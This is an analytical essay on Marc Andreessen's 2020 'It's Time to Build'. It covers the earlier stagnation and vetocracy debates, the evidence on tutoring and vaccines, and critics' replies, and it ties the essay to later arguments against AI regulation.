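# Marc Andreessen's "It's Time to Build" and the case against AI regulation

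## Andreessen, his firm and the debate over stagnation before 2020

*It's Time to Build* is a short essay that the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published on 18 April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. He blamed Western countries' failures in the pandemic on an unwillingness to build. The essay does not mention AI, but Andreessen ended both of his 2023 essays on technology and AI with the phrase "It's time to build", and the language of building now recurs in arguments against AI safety regulation. It is harder to establish how much of the case against regulation comes from the essay.

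### Andreessen and a16z

Andreessen, born in Iowa in 1971, started out as a programmer. While a student at the University of Illinois, he wrote Mosaic with a colleague, Eric Bina. It came out in 1993 and was the first web browser to show images on the same page as text. He moved to California and founded Netscape with Jim Clark, an established computer entrepreneur. Netscape's stock market debut in 1995 made Andreessen famous, and AOL bought the company in 1999. His partnership with Ben Horowitz began at his next business, Loudcloud (later Opsware), which Hewlett-Packard paid $1.6 billion for in 2007.

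In July 2009 the two men opened a venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz. It is also called a16z, because its name has 16 letters between the first "A" and the final "z". The firm began with $300 million and had $2.7 billion under management within three years. Andreessen also sits on the board of Meta, which owns Facebook and develops AI models. He became an adviser to Donald Trump in 2024, and in 2026 Trump appointed him to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

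A venture capital firm raises a fund, mostly from outside investors such as pension funds and university endowments, buys stakes in young companies, and gets paid when one of those companies lists on the stock market or is sold. The firm typically keeps a yearly fee of around 2% of the fund and about a fifth of any profit. By industry convention, the partners need to put up only 1% of the capital themselves, according to *What happened to the future?*, the manifesto of the rival firm Founders Fund, whose partners and staff supply about 20% of theirs. Most investments return little, so a fund depends on a few very large successes. Skype was an early one for a16z, which joined a group that bought a majority of the company in 2009 at a valuation of $2.75 billion. Microsoft bought Skype for $8.5 billion in 2011.

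Critics often point to a16z's business model. A rule that raises a start-up's costs or delays its product lowers the value of the firm's holdings, many of which are now in AI. The firm has backed the French model developer Mistral AI and the German image-generation company Black Forest Labs. In July 2025 it led a $2 billion first funding round for Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI start-up. Andreessen therefore has a financial interest in the debate over AI regulation, though this does not make his arguments wrong.

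He has never hidden his financial interest. In *Why Software Is Eating the World*, a piece for The Wall Street Journal, Andreessen (2011) listed his firm's stakes in Facebook, Groupon, Skype, Twitter, Zynga and Foursquare near the start and ended, "I know where I'm putting my money." He argued that software companies were about to take over large parts of the economy because the technology finally worked and had become cheap to deliver. A customer paid about $150,000 a month to run a basic internet application in 2000 and about $1,500 a month in 2011. His main example was the bookseller Borders, which handed its online sales to Amazon in 2001 because it thought them unimportant, and was bankrupt a decade later. He expected software to transform health care and education next, and a16z was already funding start-ups in both.

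The 2011 piece hardly mentions regulation. The obstacles Andreessen named were a weak economy, a shortage of skilled workers, and the new companies' need to justify their valuations. He counted reliable business and contract law among America's advantages. He complained later that institutions stand in the way of builders, and by then other people had been making the same or a similar complaint for years.

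### Had progress slowed down?

In the same year the economist Tyler Cowen published *The Great Stagnation*, a short book with a much gloomier message. Cowen argued that the United States had grown rich on "low-hanging fruit": free land, a run of technological breakthroughs, and a large supply of bright children who had not yet had much schooling. By the 1970s, he argued, the country had picked most of it. He called what remained a "technological plateau", a phrase Baskin quotes from the book in *Progress Studies*, an interview with Cowen.

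Cowen's main evidence was that the typical American family's income grew far more slowly after 1973 than before. A reviewer for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes Cowen's estimate that median family income would have passed $90,000 had it kept growing at its earlier postwar rate. The reviewer reasonably objected that output per person had kept growing at a fairly healthy rate since 1973, so whatever held back the median family had not held back the economy to the same degree.

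The social scientist Lane Kenworthy put numbers on the gap, which the blog Asymptosis reproduced in *It's Not the Innovation, It's the Distribution*:

| Growth per year, after inflation | 1947–73 | 1973–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per family | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| Median family income | 2.7% | 0.7% |

Growth in the whole economy fell by about a third, while income growth for the median family fell by about three quarters. A slowdown in invention could explain the drop in overall growth, but it is much harder to see how it could explain the rest of the drop for the median family, which looks like a change in who received the gains. By Kenworthy's figures, the median family, whose income was $64,000 in 2007, would have had roughly Cowen's $90,000 if its income had kept pace with GDP per family, and about $125,000 if it had kept growing at the old rate of 2.7% a year. The $90,000 therefore measures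 how far typical families fell behind the economy, and is a poor guide to how far the economy itself slowed. In a comment at Econlib (2011), Cowen still called the slowdown in median income "striking, not slight".

Peter Thiel, the investor behind Founders Fund, made the same complaint about machines. His best-known line is "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters", which refers to Twitter's message limit at the time. Wang's *Why Is Peter Thiel Pessimistic About Technological Innovation?* traces it to the opening of the Founders Fund manifesto. The firm saw disappointing progress in medicine, robotics and energy as well as in transport. Putting a kilogram into orbit cost about $19,000, barely changed since the 1960s, and travel time across the Atlantic was increasing for the first time since the Industrial Revolution.

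Founders Fund's manifesto laid much of the blame on venture capitalists, who had stopped funding transformational technology in the late 1990s and funded trivial improvements instead. The manifesto is also a sales pitch for a fund that promised to do otherwise. It fits oddly with Andreessen's essay, because its example of a fashionable and expensive investment is Groupon, one of the a16z holdings he disclosed. Andreessen had also cited the revenue of the maker of Angry Birds as a sign of software's rise. In a debate with him that Wang quotes, Thiel pointed out that an iPhone had as much computing power as the Apollo missions, and that people were using it to throw angry birds at pigs.

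Thiel made a broader economic case in "The End of the Future", an essay for National Review in October 2011. He argued that rapid progress in science and technology should have raised wages, but real wages had stagnated since 1973. Kenworthy's objection applies here too. *The Future Has Been Called Off, Says Venture Capitalist Peter Thiel*, an article in the magazine Reason, used a better test, total factor productivity. This is the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital cannot explain, and economists use it as a rough gauge of technical change. In the United States it grew by 1.9% a year in the 1960s, 0.9% in the 1970s, 1.1% in the 1980s, 1.3% in the 1990s and 0.7% in the 2000s. Because the measure does not depend on how workers and owners divide the proceeds, it is better evidence of a slowdown than family incomes are, though it also shows a partial recovery in the 1980s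 and 1990s, during the supposed stagnation.

Progress seems to have slowed without stopping. Freethink's *If progress has stalled, we need to know why*, whose author began as a sceptic, concludes that American progress has slipped from its peak in the late nineteenth to mid-twentieth century but is still fast by pre-industrial standards. This leaves the cause open, and the right policy depends on the cause. If the easy discoveries have already been made, or investors have become less willing to take risks, repealing regulations may not help much.

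### Vetocracy and progress studies

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama put law and government at the centre of his explanation. He described a "vetocracy", a system in which many parties can stop the government from acting and few mechanisms exist to force a decision. In *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (2013), an essay for The American Interest, he traced it to the combination of polarised parties, organised interest groups and a constitution full of checks and balances. His best example is the Port of Oakland's plan in the 1970s to dredge its harbour for a new generation of container ships. Several federal agencies and their Californian counterparts had to approve, opponents challenged one plan after another in court, and the final plan did not emerge until 1994, at many times the original cost estimate.

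Fukuyama added more cases in *Too Much Law and Too Little Infrastructure* (2016), for the same magazine. The environmental review of a project to raise the Bayonne Bridge, which links New Jersey to Staten Island, ran to 10,000 pages and took five years. He also reported that opponents take only about 1% of federal actions under the main environmental review law to court, which seems to weaken his argument. He answered that the threat of a lawsuit does the damage, because officials who expect one write enormous reports to protect themselves, whether or not anyone sues. That is plausible, but it makes the harm from vetoes hard to measure, since most of it lies in projects that nobody attempted or that took longer than they should have.

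Fukuyama's remedy for vetocracy was an executive with enough authority to weigh competing interests and decide. He rejected simply scrapping regulation and closing agencies, because markets left alone would not protect civil rights or the environment. His example was Germany, where a single authority typically reviews a project in about six months and the grounds for suing are narrow.

*How the Vetocracy Paralyzes Progress*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, distinguishes vetocracy from ordinary red tape. Rules that govern conduct need to be judged one by one on their merits, whereas vetocracy concerns who has the power to block. A law that makes an AI developer test a model before release is a rule of conduct, and it becomes a veto only if some agency or litigant can use it to stop the release.

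The last contribution before the pandemic came in July 2019, when Cowen and Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, called in The Atlantic for a new discipline of "progress studies". Cowen posted the core of the argument on his blog, Marginal Revolution, as *We need a new science of progress* (2019). By progress they meant the economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organisational advances that had raised living standards over the past two centuries. They argued that nobody studied it as a subject in its own right, and their deeper goal was to speed it up. New Savanna's *A call for progress studies* (2019) excerpts one piece of their evidence, which is that discoveries that improved life for everyone had come out of very small places, such as Silicon Valley for software and the Basel region for life sciences today. They concluded that some environments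 must be much better at producing progress than others, and that perhaps people could design them deliberately.

Many academics were annoyed and, according to Coyle (2019), herself an economist, pointed to the large body of research that already existed. Cowen replied that the article discussed such earlier work in at least nine paragraphs, and that the problem was how scattered the work was across fields. Some people still answered the call, and Collison lists among the responses a new online magazine, Works in Progress, and a number of talks and newsletters. So by early 2020 there was already a small audience for an essay about why rich countries had stopped building.

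### Terms from the later disputes

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the established firms it is meant to control. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader accused the New Deal agencies of this because he thought they worked too closely with carmakers and drug companies. According to Persuasion's *An Abundance Reading List*, his movement inspired a couple of generations of law students to sue government agencies to block them. The effort to fight capture thus helped create the vetoes that Fukuyama complained about.

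The precautionary principle holds that authorities should restrain an activity that might do serious harm, even if nobody has proved that it will. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Some AI researchers believe that advanced AI poses such a risk. The two ideas often appear together because proof of an extinction would come too late to prevent it.

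A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Lawmakers often define frontier models by how much computing power or money went into training them. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds, so that anyone can run or modify it. Start-ups like open-weight models because they can build on them without a larger company's permission. That same freedom worries some safety researchers, because a developer cannot recall the parameters after publishing them.

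### The shortages of spring 2020

The stagnation debate had drawn on productivity statistics and bridges until March 2020, when medical shortages provided a more immediate example. That month the US Department of Health and Human Services said the country had about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks its medical workers would need in a year of full-blown pandemic. In a telephone survey by the department's inspector general between 23 and 27 March, administrators at 323 hospitals described severe shortages of testing supplies, widespread shortages of protective equipment and an uncertain supply of ventilators.

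Many of the scarce supplies were simple. Laboratories were short of cotton swabs and common reagents as well as the tests themselves, as Andreessen noted with some amazement three weeks later, and hospitals lacked surgical masks and gowns. While he was writing, New York City was appealing for rain ponchos for its medical staff to wear instead of gowns.

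## What the 2020 essay argues

Andreessen opened by claiming that every Western institution had been unprepared for the coronavirus, despite many warnings. He declined to blame any one party or government, because no Western country, state or city had been ready. He reasoned that such a widespread failure must have a deeper cause than any one politician.

That holds only as far as the failure was general. Countries that were equally unprepared went on to have very different pandemics, and a shared Western failing cannot explain the differences among Western countries. New Zealand, a Western country by most definitions, had no known active cases by early June 2020. The gap was wider still outside the West. By June 2021 the virus had killed 183 of every 100,000 Americans and 2 of every 100,000 Taiwanese, according to Stratechery, a newsletter about the technology business.

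Andreessen then divided the failure into a lack of foresight, which he covered in one sentence, and a failure of action, "specifically our widespread inability to *build*", which is the subject of the rest of the essay. The two are harder to separate than he suggests. A country runs out of masks in a pandemic because nobody paid beforehand for a stockpile or spare factory capacity. That is a failure both to build and to insure against a rare event, and a country full of energetic builders could easily make the same mistake.

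### From ventilators to flying cars

The essay's list of medical shortages includes swabs, gowns, ventilators, intensive care beds and negative-pressure rooms, which keep infected air from escaping. Andreessen also complained that the government collects taxes from everyone but had never built a system for sending money back quickly. He overstated this a little, because the Treasury had started paying stimulus money into people's bank accounts that same week, though people whose details it lacked had to wait for a cheque. He accepted that vaccines are hard to develop, but concluded that the country had chosen not to have masks and bank transfers, since those are easy.

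He saw the same choice throughout American life. San Francisco builds so few homes that ordinary people cannot move there for the jobs, and the makers of the television series *Westworld* filmed their American city of the future in Singapore. The best universities teach a tiny share of the 4 million Americans who turn 18 each year. American companies moved production abroad although they knew how to build highly automated factories at home. He also asked for supersonic aircraft, millions of delivery drones, high-speed trains, monorails, hyperloops (passenger pods in near-vacuum tubes) and flying cars. Peter Thiel had complained about the lack of flying cars a decade earlier, when Andreessen was celebrating software companies.

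The essay uses "building" loosely, for projects whose obstacles have little in common. Planning rules and neighbours' objections stop developers from putting up apartment blocks they want to build in San Francisco. Harvard has the money to teach many more students but prefers not to. Supersonic airliners faced a 1973 federal ban on civil supersonic flight over land. Nobody had shown that a hyperloop could carry passengers at a sensible price. A politician who wanted to act on the essay would need separate policies for these problems, such as zoning reform for the apartments and basic engineering research for the hyperloop.

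### Finding the cause by elimination

Andreessen looked for one cause behind all the examples by elimination. He ruled out money because the United States had paid for long wars and repeated bailouts, and Congress had just passed a $2 trillion rescue package in two weeks. He ruled out capitalism because all these fields are lucrative and should attract investors. He also ruled out technical competence, because the country already has skyscrapers, hospitals and smartphones. He concluded that "the problem is desire," and added inertia, regulatory capture and a lack of will.

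Andreessen's argument by elimination works only if his list of possible causes is complete. It leaves out law and procedure, which Francis Fukuyama had been writing about for years under the name of vetocracy. Regulatory capture explains only part of this problem, since the people who block an apartment building are mostly homeowners using their legal rights. Ezra Klein, then at the news site Vox, centred his reply to the essay on vetocracy. The list also leaves out the insurance problem, in which everyone would benefit from spare mask factories but no single company can profit from keeping one.

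He was also too quick to dismiss the possible causes he did name. The rescue package shows that Washington could find $2 trillion in a panic, but not that money was reaching the people who could have used it. An article in Future, an online magazine that a16z launched in 2021, describes how its authors contacted leading scientists in March 2020 and were surprised to learn that funding for COVID-19 research was not readily available. His point about capitalism nearly contradicts itself, because if a field is lucrative and investors still do not build in it, something other than a lack of desire for profit is probably stopping them. In housing, scarcity makes the field lucrative for people who already own property, and new building would cost them money. As for competence, a skyline shows what earlier generations could do, and a country that gets better at making phones can still lose the ability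 to build railways.

The weakest step in the argument is the last, that Americans have not built because they do not want to. If the only evidence for this is that they have not built, then "desire" does not explain the failure. Andreessen would need separate evidence of what people want, such as votes, surveys or the prices they will pay. That evidence is mixed because Americans disagree, which his "we" obscures. Someone who spends half a salary on rent to live in San Francisco clearly wants homes there, while a neighbour who opposes them at a planning meeting clearly does not.

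Andreessen makes a better point when he writes that we need to want these things "more than we want to prevent these things". Here he treats desire as a contest between groups, and a researcher can study who wins it and under what rules. But that soon requires studying institutions, which Andreessen said very little about. The passage makes more sense as encouragement than as diagnosis. He was trying to change what his readers wanted, and for that it did not matter much whether he had the causes in the right order.

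### The challenges to right and left

Andreessen wanted to keep building separate from ideology, and he set each side of American politics a task. He thought the right instinctively favours production but too often gives in to forces that hold back competition. He told it to fight crony capitalism, regulatory capture, entrenched oligopolies, risky offshoring and share buybacks in place of product development. He also asked it to give unapologetic political support to investment in new industries, factories and science.

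Andreessen told the left, which prefers the public sector, to "prove the superior model" by showing that government can build better hospitals, schools, transport and housing. He named the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs the health service for former soldiers, as a possible starting point. He also cited the free-market economist Milton Friedman's remark that the great mistake is to judge public programmes by their intentions instead of their results, and suggested that the left take it as a challenge.

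The left has the harder task because it has to produce results before it earns agreement, while the right mainly has to be more faithful to what it already believes. Still, the offer to the left is real, and some of the essay's suggestions would need a forceful state. Andreessen asked why regulators and taxpayers should not demand that Harvard, which receives public money, take 100,000 or even a million students a year. To enforce that demand, regulators would have to use public power to make a private university grow.

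The essay ends by calling on everyone to ask each other "what are you building?" Helping or teaching other people to build, and taking care of people, also count as answers. Andreessen expects criticism and invites his critics to propose other things to build, saying that he would probably agree with them. The invitation is disarming, but it tilts the discussion toward critics who would build something different. Critics who think that a particular thing should not exist, or should wait until someone has tested it, have no way to answer the question.

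### Why schools get dearer and televisions get cheaper

Andreessen makes the essay's one economic argument near the end. He says prices fall quickly for things Americans build in huge quantities, like computers and televisions, and keep rising for things they don't build enough of, like housing, schools and hospitals. He concludes that the way to restore the American dream of a home and a family is to build more of what is in short supply.

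Economists have a rival explanation for much of this pattern, called Baumol's cost disease. William Baumol developed it with William Bowen in the 1960s while they were studying the finances of the performing arts. A string quartet still needs four players and half an hour to perform a piece by Beethoven, as it did in his day. But the players' wages have risen enormously, because people who could earn a good living elsewhere would otherwise stop playing in quartets. When productivity grows in some industries, it pulls up pay everywhere, so costs rise in the industries where productivity stays flat.

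An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose factory workers and teachers earn the same wage, wages double over thirty years, and labour is the only cost. Television factories become four times as productive. A teacher still spends 1,000 hours a year with a class of 20, which is 50 hours per pupil.

| | At the start | Thirty years later |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | $20 | $40 |
| Hours of work per television | 10 | 2.5 |
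| Cost of a television | $200 | $100 |
| Teacher's hours per pupil per year | 50 | 50 |
| Cost of a year's schooling | $1,000 | $2,000 |

In the example, a year of school used to cost as much as five televisions and now costs as much as twenty, although nobody refused to build a school and no regulator or incumbent got in the way. Opening twice as many schools would not by itself lower the price, because the country would have to hire twice as many teachers at $40 an hour, and a year's schooling would still cost $2,000.

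The example is also less gloomy than a chart of soaring prices, because a worker on the average wage can buy a year of school with 50 hours of work at both the start and the end. But a parent whose wage has risen only to $30 has to work about 67 hours for the same schooling. Lane Kenworthy's figures show that the median American family's income grew more slowly than the economy after 1973, so some of what Andreessen blamed on a lack of building may come from how the country shared its growth.

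Housing fits his argument much better. Productivity in construction has also been poor, but a large part of the price of a San Francisco flat is the price of land where the city allows building. When rules limit the number of homes, buyers compete for the existing ones, and more homes would ease this competition. The Bulwark, a political news site, disagreed in a reply to Andreessen's 2021 writing, treating housing and education as positional goods, which people value partly for how they compare with what others have. If everyone in a town gets a $50,000 raise, they compete for the same houses at higher prices and nobody ends up better housed. That assumes a fixed supply of houses, which Andreessen wanted to change. The objection is stronger against his plan for Harvard, because a degree that a million people receive every year would lose much of the prestige that makes people want it.

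Andreessen later gave a better version of the price argument. In a 2021 Noahpinion interview, *Marc Andreessen, VC and tech pioneer*, he said that software had barely touched housing, education and health care, and that new technologies and businesses should break the upward trend in their prices. This claim about productivity does answer Baumol, because if software lets one teacher teach far more pupils equally well, a year's schooling costs less. He mentioned that his firm had invested in start-ups in all three sectors. But such software may not exist, and the essay's own example from education is not encouraging.

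### Tutoring, Montessori and nuclear reactors

That example is tutoring. Andreessen wrote that one-to-one tutoring can "reliably" improve results by two standard deviations, and asked why nobody had used the internet to find every child a tutor. A gain that large would lift a pupil from the middle of the class to the 98th percentile. The figure comes from a 1984 essay by Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago. In Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (2024), Paul von Hippel found that the figure rests almost entirely on the dissertations of two of Bloom's doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke.

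Von Hippel admired Anania and Burke's experiments. They randomly assigned pupils to ordinary lessons, to tutoring, or to ordinary lessons with extra quizzes and corrections. After three weeks, the tutored pupils were two standard deviations ahead of those in ordinary lessons. But the test made large gains easy, because it covered only what the pupils had just studied, either probability or map-making, chosen because they knew nothing about it. The tutored pupils also got the extra quizzes and corrections, and about an hour more teaching a week. Pupils who had the quizzes and corrections without a tutor gained about 1.1 standard deviations, so tutoring itself accounts for roughly 0.9.

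Later estimates are much lower. In *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024) pooled 265 randomised trials, then looked separately at large American programmes that used standardised tests.

| Evidence | Average gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anania and Burke's experiments | 2.0 |
| Review of 65 studies (1982) | 0.33 |
| Review of 96 randomised studies (2020) | 0.37 |
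| Kraft and colleagues, all 265 trials | 0.42 |
| Kraft and colleagues, programmes with 400 to 999 pupils | 0.21 |
| Kraft and colleagues, programmes with 1,000 pupils or more | 0.16 |

The bottom row is the most relevant to Andreessen's proposal because he wanted a tutor for every child. In programmes of that size, the gain is about a twelfth of the one he cited, enough to move an average pupil up to about the 56th percentile. CommonWealth Beacon reported that a Nashville programme with nearly 7,000 pupils produced modest gains in reading and none in mathematics.

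The United States has since tried something close to what he asked for. Kraft and colleagues cite an estimate that states and school districts spent more than $3 billion of federal aid on tutoring after the pandemic. By December 2022, 37% of public schools said they offered an intensive form of it. Lack of desire was no longer the obstacle, but larger programmes had more pupils per tutor and fewer hours of tutoring, and the quality of delivery often slipped. Good tutoring stays expensive because of Baumol's cost disease. Education Next reports that a well-regarded programme in Chicago, with two pupils to a tutor, cost $3,500 to $4,300 per pupil per year and raised mathematics scores by 0.16 to 0.37 standard deviations. That is a worthwhile result, but nobody has shown how to achieve it cheaply for millions of children.

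Andreessen also called Montessori the last major innovation in schooling and dated it to the 1960s, but Maria Montessori opened her first school in Rome in 1907. Her method became popular again in America in the 1960s, which may be what he had in mind. The mistake doesn't weaken his argument, because going more than a century without a major innovation would be worse than going fifty years, though many teachers would say there have been important innovations since Montessori.

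His claim about nuclear power was more accurate. He cited unnamed "energy experts" who say that a few thousand new reactors could replace all the world's carbon-based electricity generation. A large one-gigawatt reactor running 90% of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. Coal, gas and oil plants were generating roughly 17,000 terawatt-hours a year when he wrote, so replacing them would take about 2,150 reactors. The world then had around 440, which had taken more than sixty years to build. His number is right, but it doesn't account for cost or construction time. Building the reactors also would not "solve the climate crisis", in his words, because most cars, boilers and blast furnaces do not run on electricity.

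### The vaccine as a test

Andreessen hoped that scientists would invent a Covid-19 vaccine, but he doubted that the country had the factories to make it or could deploy it in time. He pointed out that the Ebola vaccine had taken five years to get through regulatory testing after the 2014 outbreak. In a 2021 essay, which Casa de Investimentos published in Portuguese as *A Tecnologia Salva o Mundo* ("Technology Saves the World"), he said he had expected lockdowns to last for up to five years.

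A vaccine was already being tested and funded when the essay came out. The biotechnology company Moderna had designed it within 48 hours of the virus's genetic sequence being published, according to the notes to a podcast, a16z's *The mRNA Revolution with Moderna CEO Stephane Bancel*. The National Institutes of Health, a government agency, gave it to the first volunteers on 16 March 2020, as Pharma Manufacturing's *Moderna gets $483M BARDA grant for COVID-19 vax* (2020) noted. On 16 April, two days before the essay came out, Moderna (2020) announced an award of up to $483 million from BARDA, the federal agency that pays for defences against pandemics, to develop the vaccine and prepare to manufacture it on a large scale.

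On 15 May the government announced Operation Warp Speed, a joint programme of the health and defence departments. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, records that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised two vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after scientists had sequenced the virus. The first Americans got their shots on 14 December. No earlier vaccine had been developed nearly as fast. Even a16z's podcast on the Moderna vaccine, released that month, admitted that a year earlier "none of us would believe" that such vaccines would be a household name.

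How the programme saved time matters for Andreessen's argument. Companies usually run trials one after another. Two of the manufacturers told GAO they do this partly to limit their losses, because each stage is costly and its results help them decide whether to pay for the next. Warp Speed's companies overlapped the stages and began large-scale production before they knew whether their vaccines worked. In some cases the government carried the financial risk of that early production. The two departments had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. Pfizer, which made the other authorised vaccine with the German company BioNTech, paid for its own development but had a government order for 100 million doses months before the vaccine was authorised.

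One important obstacle was a lack of money that somebody was prepared to lose, though Andreessen had ruled out a lack of money as a cause. He could fairly reply that the money became available once the government wanted a vaccine badly enough, which is what he meant by will. Even so, that will produced nothing until it took the form of contracts and public spending. The episode also counts against the view that building fast requires getting rid of the regulator. The FDA issued guidance on speeding up development and used its emergency powers, but every company still tested its vaccine on small groups before the large trials. The authorisations rested on trials that showed about 95% efficacy, with around two months of monitoring after the second dose.

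Andreessen's worry about factories proved more accurate than his worry about approval. Operation Warp Speed aimed to produce 300 million vaccine doses, but the companies had released 63.7 million by 31 January 2021. There were too few suitable plants, and one manufacturer waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to ship within a week.

Andreessen's 2021 essay gave the technology industry the overwhelming share of the credit for America's early exit from the pandemic. It described Moderna as a product of the American venture capital system and left out the public money behind its vaccine. In an interview with Noahpinion, he contrasted the private sector's success with the "systematic failure of virtually all public sector entities". Venture capital helped create Moderna, and many public bodies failed badly, but the contrast is far too sharp. In April 2020, Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane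 Bancel, said an award from BARDA, a federal agency, would let the company supply millions of doses a month that year, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *BARDA pledges up to $483m for Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine work* (2020). In July the agency added up to $472 million for the final trial.

Stratechery also argued that the successes Andreessen praised in 2021, from the new vaccines to remote work, depended on things people had built before the pandemic. If so, the "widespread inability to build" he described in April 2020 was less widespread than he had said.

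### No AI, and little about regulation

The essay does not mention AI or any risk that a new technology might pose to humanity. It does not attack regulation in general. Andreessen named no law that he wanted repealed, and his only complaints about regulation were the slow approval of the Ebola vaccine and the power of incumbents to bend rules in their favour. He said that government had failed, along with everyone else, and dared its supporters to make it work, but he did not attack the public sector as such. The essay has no list of enemies like the one in his 2023 manifesto.

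The essay also doesn't explain how to decide whether something is worth building. That question hardly arises for masks and homes, but it is the whole dispute when a technology might do serious harm. Anyone who quotes the essay against an AI law therefore needs a separate argument that the law would prevent more good than harm.

By mid-2021, Andreessen's tone had changed. In the Noahpinion interview, he accused much of the political system of trying to stifle the private sector with "regulatory handcuffs". Asked about AI, he called it "just software, math, numbers" and said that computers "still do exactly what we tell them".

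## Responses to the essay and the abundance movement

Within days of publication, the essay had both admirers and critics. Tyler Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution carried its opening paragraphs with the comment "Highly recommended." John Gruber (2020), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, found it inspiring and was baffled that anyone considered it controversial. He was sarcastic about people who asked what a rich venture capitalist could know about building things. His sarcasm was fair, since Andreessen had co-written a web browser and founded companies. The more serious critics mostly agreed that Americans should build more, but they disagreed with Andreessen about what was stopping them and who would have to pay.

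### Ezra Klein's reply

Ezra Klein replied on Vox with "Why We Can't Build". According to the extract in Astral Codex Ten's *Ezra Klein On Vetocracy*, he thought Andreessen had underestimated how much Americans want to build. In almost twenty years of covering Congress, Klein had seen many proposals for universal pre-school, clean energy, drug-development prizes and new housing. "They just don't pass," he wrote. He blamed institutions that had become "biased against action rather than toward it", and called the result a vetocracy, Fukuyama's term.

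Klein saw the problem in private companies as well as in government. In The New Republic's summary, the vetoes ranged from the Senate filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block most bills, to shareholders who prefer quick profits to risky long-term investments. In a passage that Gruber quoted, Klein proposed abolishing the filibuster, simplifying the committee system and letting majorities carry out their programmes.

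Klein supplied the cause that Andreessen's argument by elimination had left out. His evidence from Congress is thin, though, because politicians can easily propose bills. His position was also closer to Andreessen's than he seemed to think. Asked why nobody abolishes the filibuster, Klein said that legislators in both parties fear what their opponents might build more than they value their own plans. Andreessen had also treated building as a contest between people who want something and people who want to stop it. Klein added that the rules favour the second group.

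Andreessen could answer part of Klein's objection from his own essay, which blamed inertia and regulatory capture as well as a lack of desire, but he had no answer to which rules should change. Two years later he had moved towards Klein's view. Bloomberg News' *Marc Andreessen Laments American 'Vetocracy'* (2022) describes a conference in Washington that May at which he contrasted the present with the age of public projects such as the Hoover Dam, the Golden Gate Bridge and the Manhattan Project.

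Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked why vetoes accumulate. He retold Klein's history, in which citizens demanded a say after planners such as New York's Robert Moses had bulldozed neighbourhoods without consulting anyone. He added that officials get blamed for visible failures but almost never for missed opportunities. The bankruptcy of Solyndra, a solar company that had borrowed money from the Obama administration, was widely publicised, but nobody hears about the company that would have succeeded with a little more public money. As a result, each scandal leads to a new safeguard, and existing safeguards are never removed.

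Alexander also pointed out on Astral Codex Ten that some of the vetoes prevent abuses, as they were meant to, so a government that removes them may get more abuses. Andreessen's essay does not address this difficulty. Somebody has to decide which checks do more good than harm, and Alexander doubted that anyone could do it well or that voters would thank them for it.

He also asked why the American government's rulebook keeps growing if the government can no longer do anything. His answer was that a vetocracy can still restrain people, itself included, even when it has lost the ability to carry out projects. Applied to a new technology, this would mean that government can restrict it more easily than build anything with it, which is a better argument against AI regulation than any in Andreessen's essay. But the argument is only half right about Congress, because the filibuster stops a bill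 to regulate AI companies just as it stops a bill to build a railway.

The New Republic itself complained about a lack of ambition. It argued that reforming the Senate would achieve little while Democratic voters and politicians preferred competent managers to people with large plans. Joe Biden, then about to become the party's nominee, did not even want to end the filibuster. The magazine also found Andreessen's challenge to the left unfair, because he had dared the public sector to prove itself after decades of policies that had cut its capacity to do so. It added that public money had helped create the computer, the microchip and the smartphone, which he credited to "our forefathers and foremothers" without asking who had paid. Andreessen asks government to do more in several passages, but none of them addresses that objection.

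### Who pays for building

Vicki Boykis (2020), a data scientist in lockdown with two small children, replied in *It's time to build – if you have the bucks*. She liked the message and wanted to know what she could build in the 0.3 hours she had left each day. Thousands of people were sewing masks at home, but hospitals needed the factories that had moved overseas twenty years earlier. Even when supplies arrived, states and hospitals had to bid against the federal government for them. In one account she cited, a Massachusetts hospital executive had to bring in his member of Congress to stop federal officials from seizing a shipment.

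Boykis concluded that only very large and well-connected organisations could get anything important done. She thought the country needed people with chisels as well as people with cranes. In a sense, she thought, it had built too much, because its systems had become too big for individuals to work through. She included venture capital among those systems. Instacart, a grocery delivery company in a16z's portfolio, was rationing the safety kits it had promised its own shoppers.

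Some of these criticisms do not apply to Andreessen's essay. He counted taking care of people as a contribution and addressed his demands to politicians, chief executives and investors as well as ordinary readers, so he was not asking parents in lockdown to develop new technology. But he never said who would finance the factories, though as a venture capitalist he was unusually well placed to discuss it.

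Ben Thompson discussed finance in *How Tech Can Build*, published in his newsletter Stratechery. He agreed with the essay and thought its sentiment mattered more than its examples. He also saw that Andreessen was asking for things his own industry was badly suited to provide. Software costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, so a successful software company can grow enormously while spending little on each additional customer, whereas a factory has to pay for materials and labour for every unit it sells. In 2012 Andreessen had told Wired that a16z would invest only in companies based on computer science.

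Thompson asked the technology industry to spread its workers around the country, which would lower their living costs and let companies survive on smaller profits. He also asked it to invest in physical businesses, such as factories, transport and defence systems, that use software to outperform their rivals. Most importantly, he wanted investors to find a way to fund companies that are likely to succeed but will never become giants.

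A hypothetical example shows why the usual venture fund avoids such companies. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of ten software start-ups. Nine fail, but the tenth returns $400 million, so the fund quadruples its money. A second fund puts $10 million into each of ten factories, and eight succeed, returning $20 million each. The second fund picks far more successful companies, but it turns $100 million into only $160 million. Its investors would have to want steadier returns than venture capitalists normally promise.

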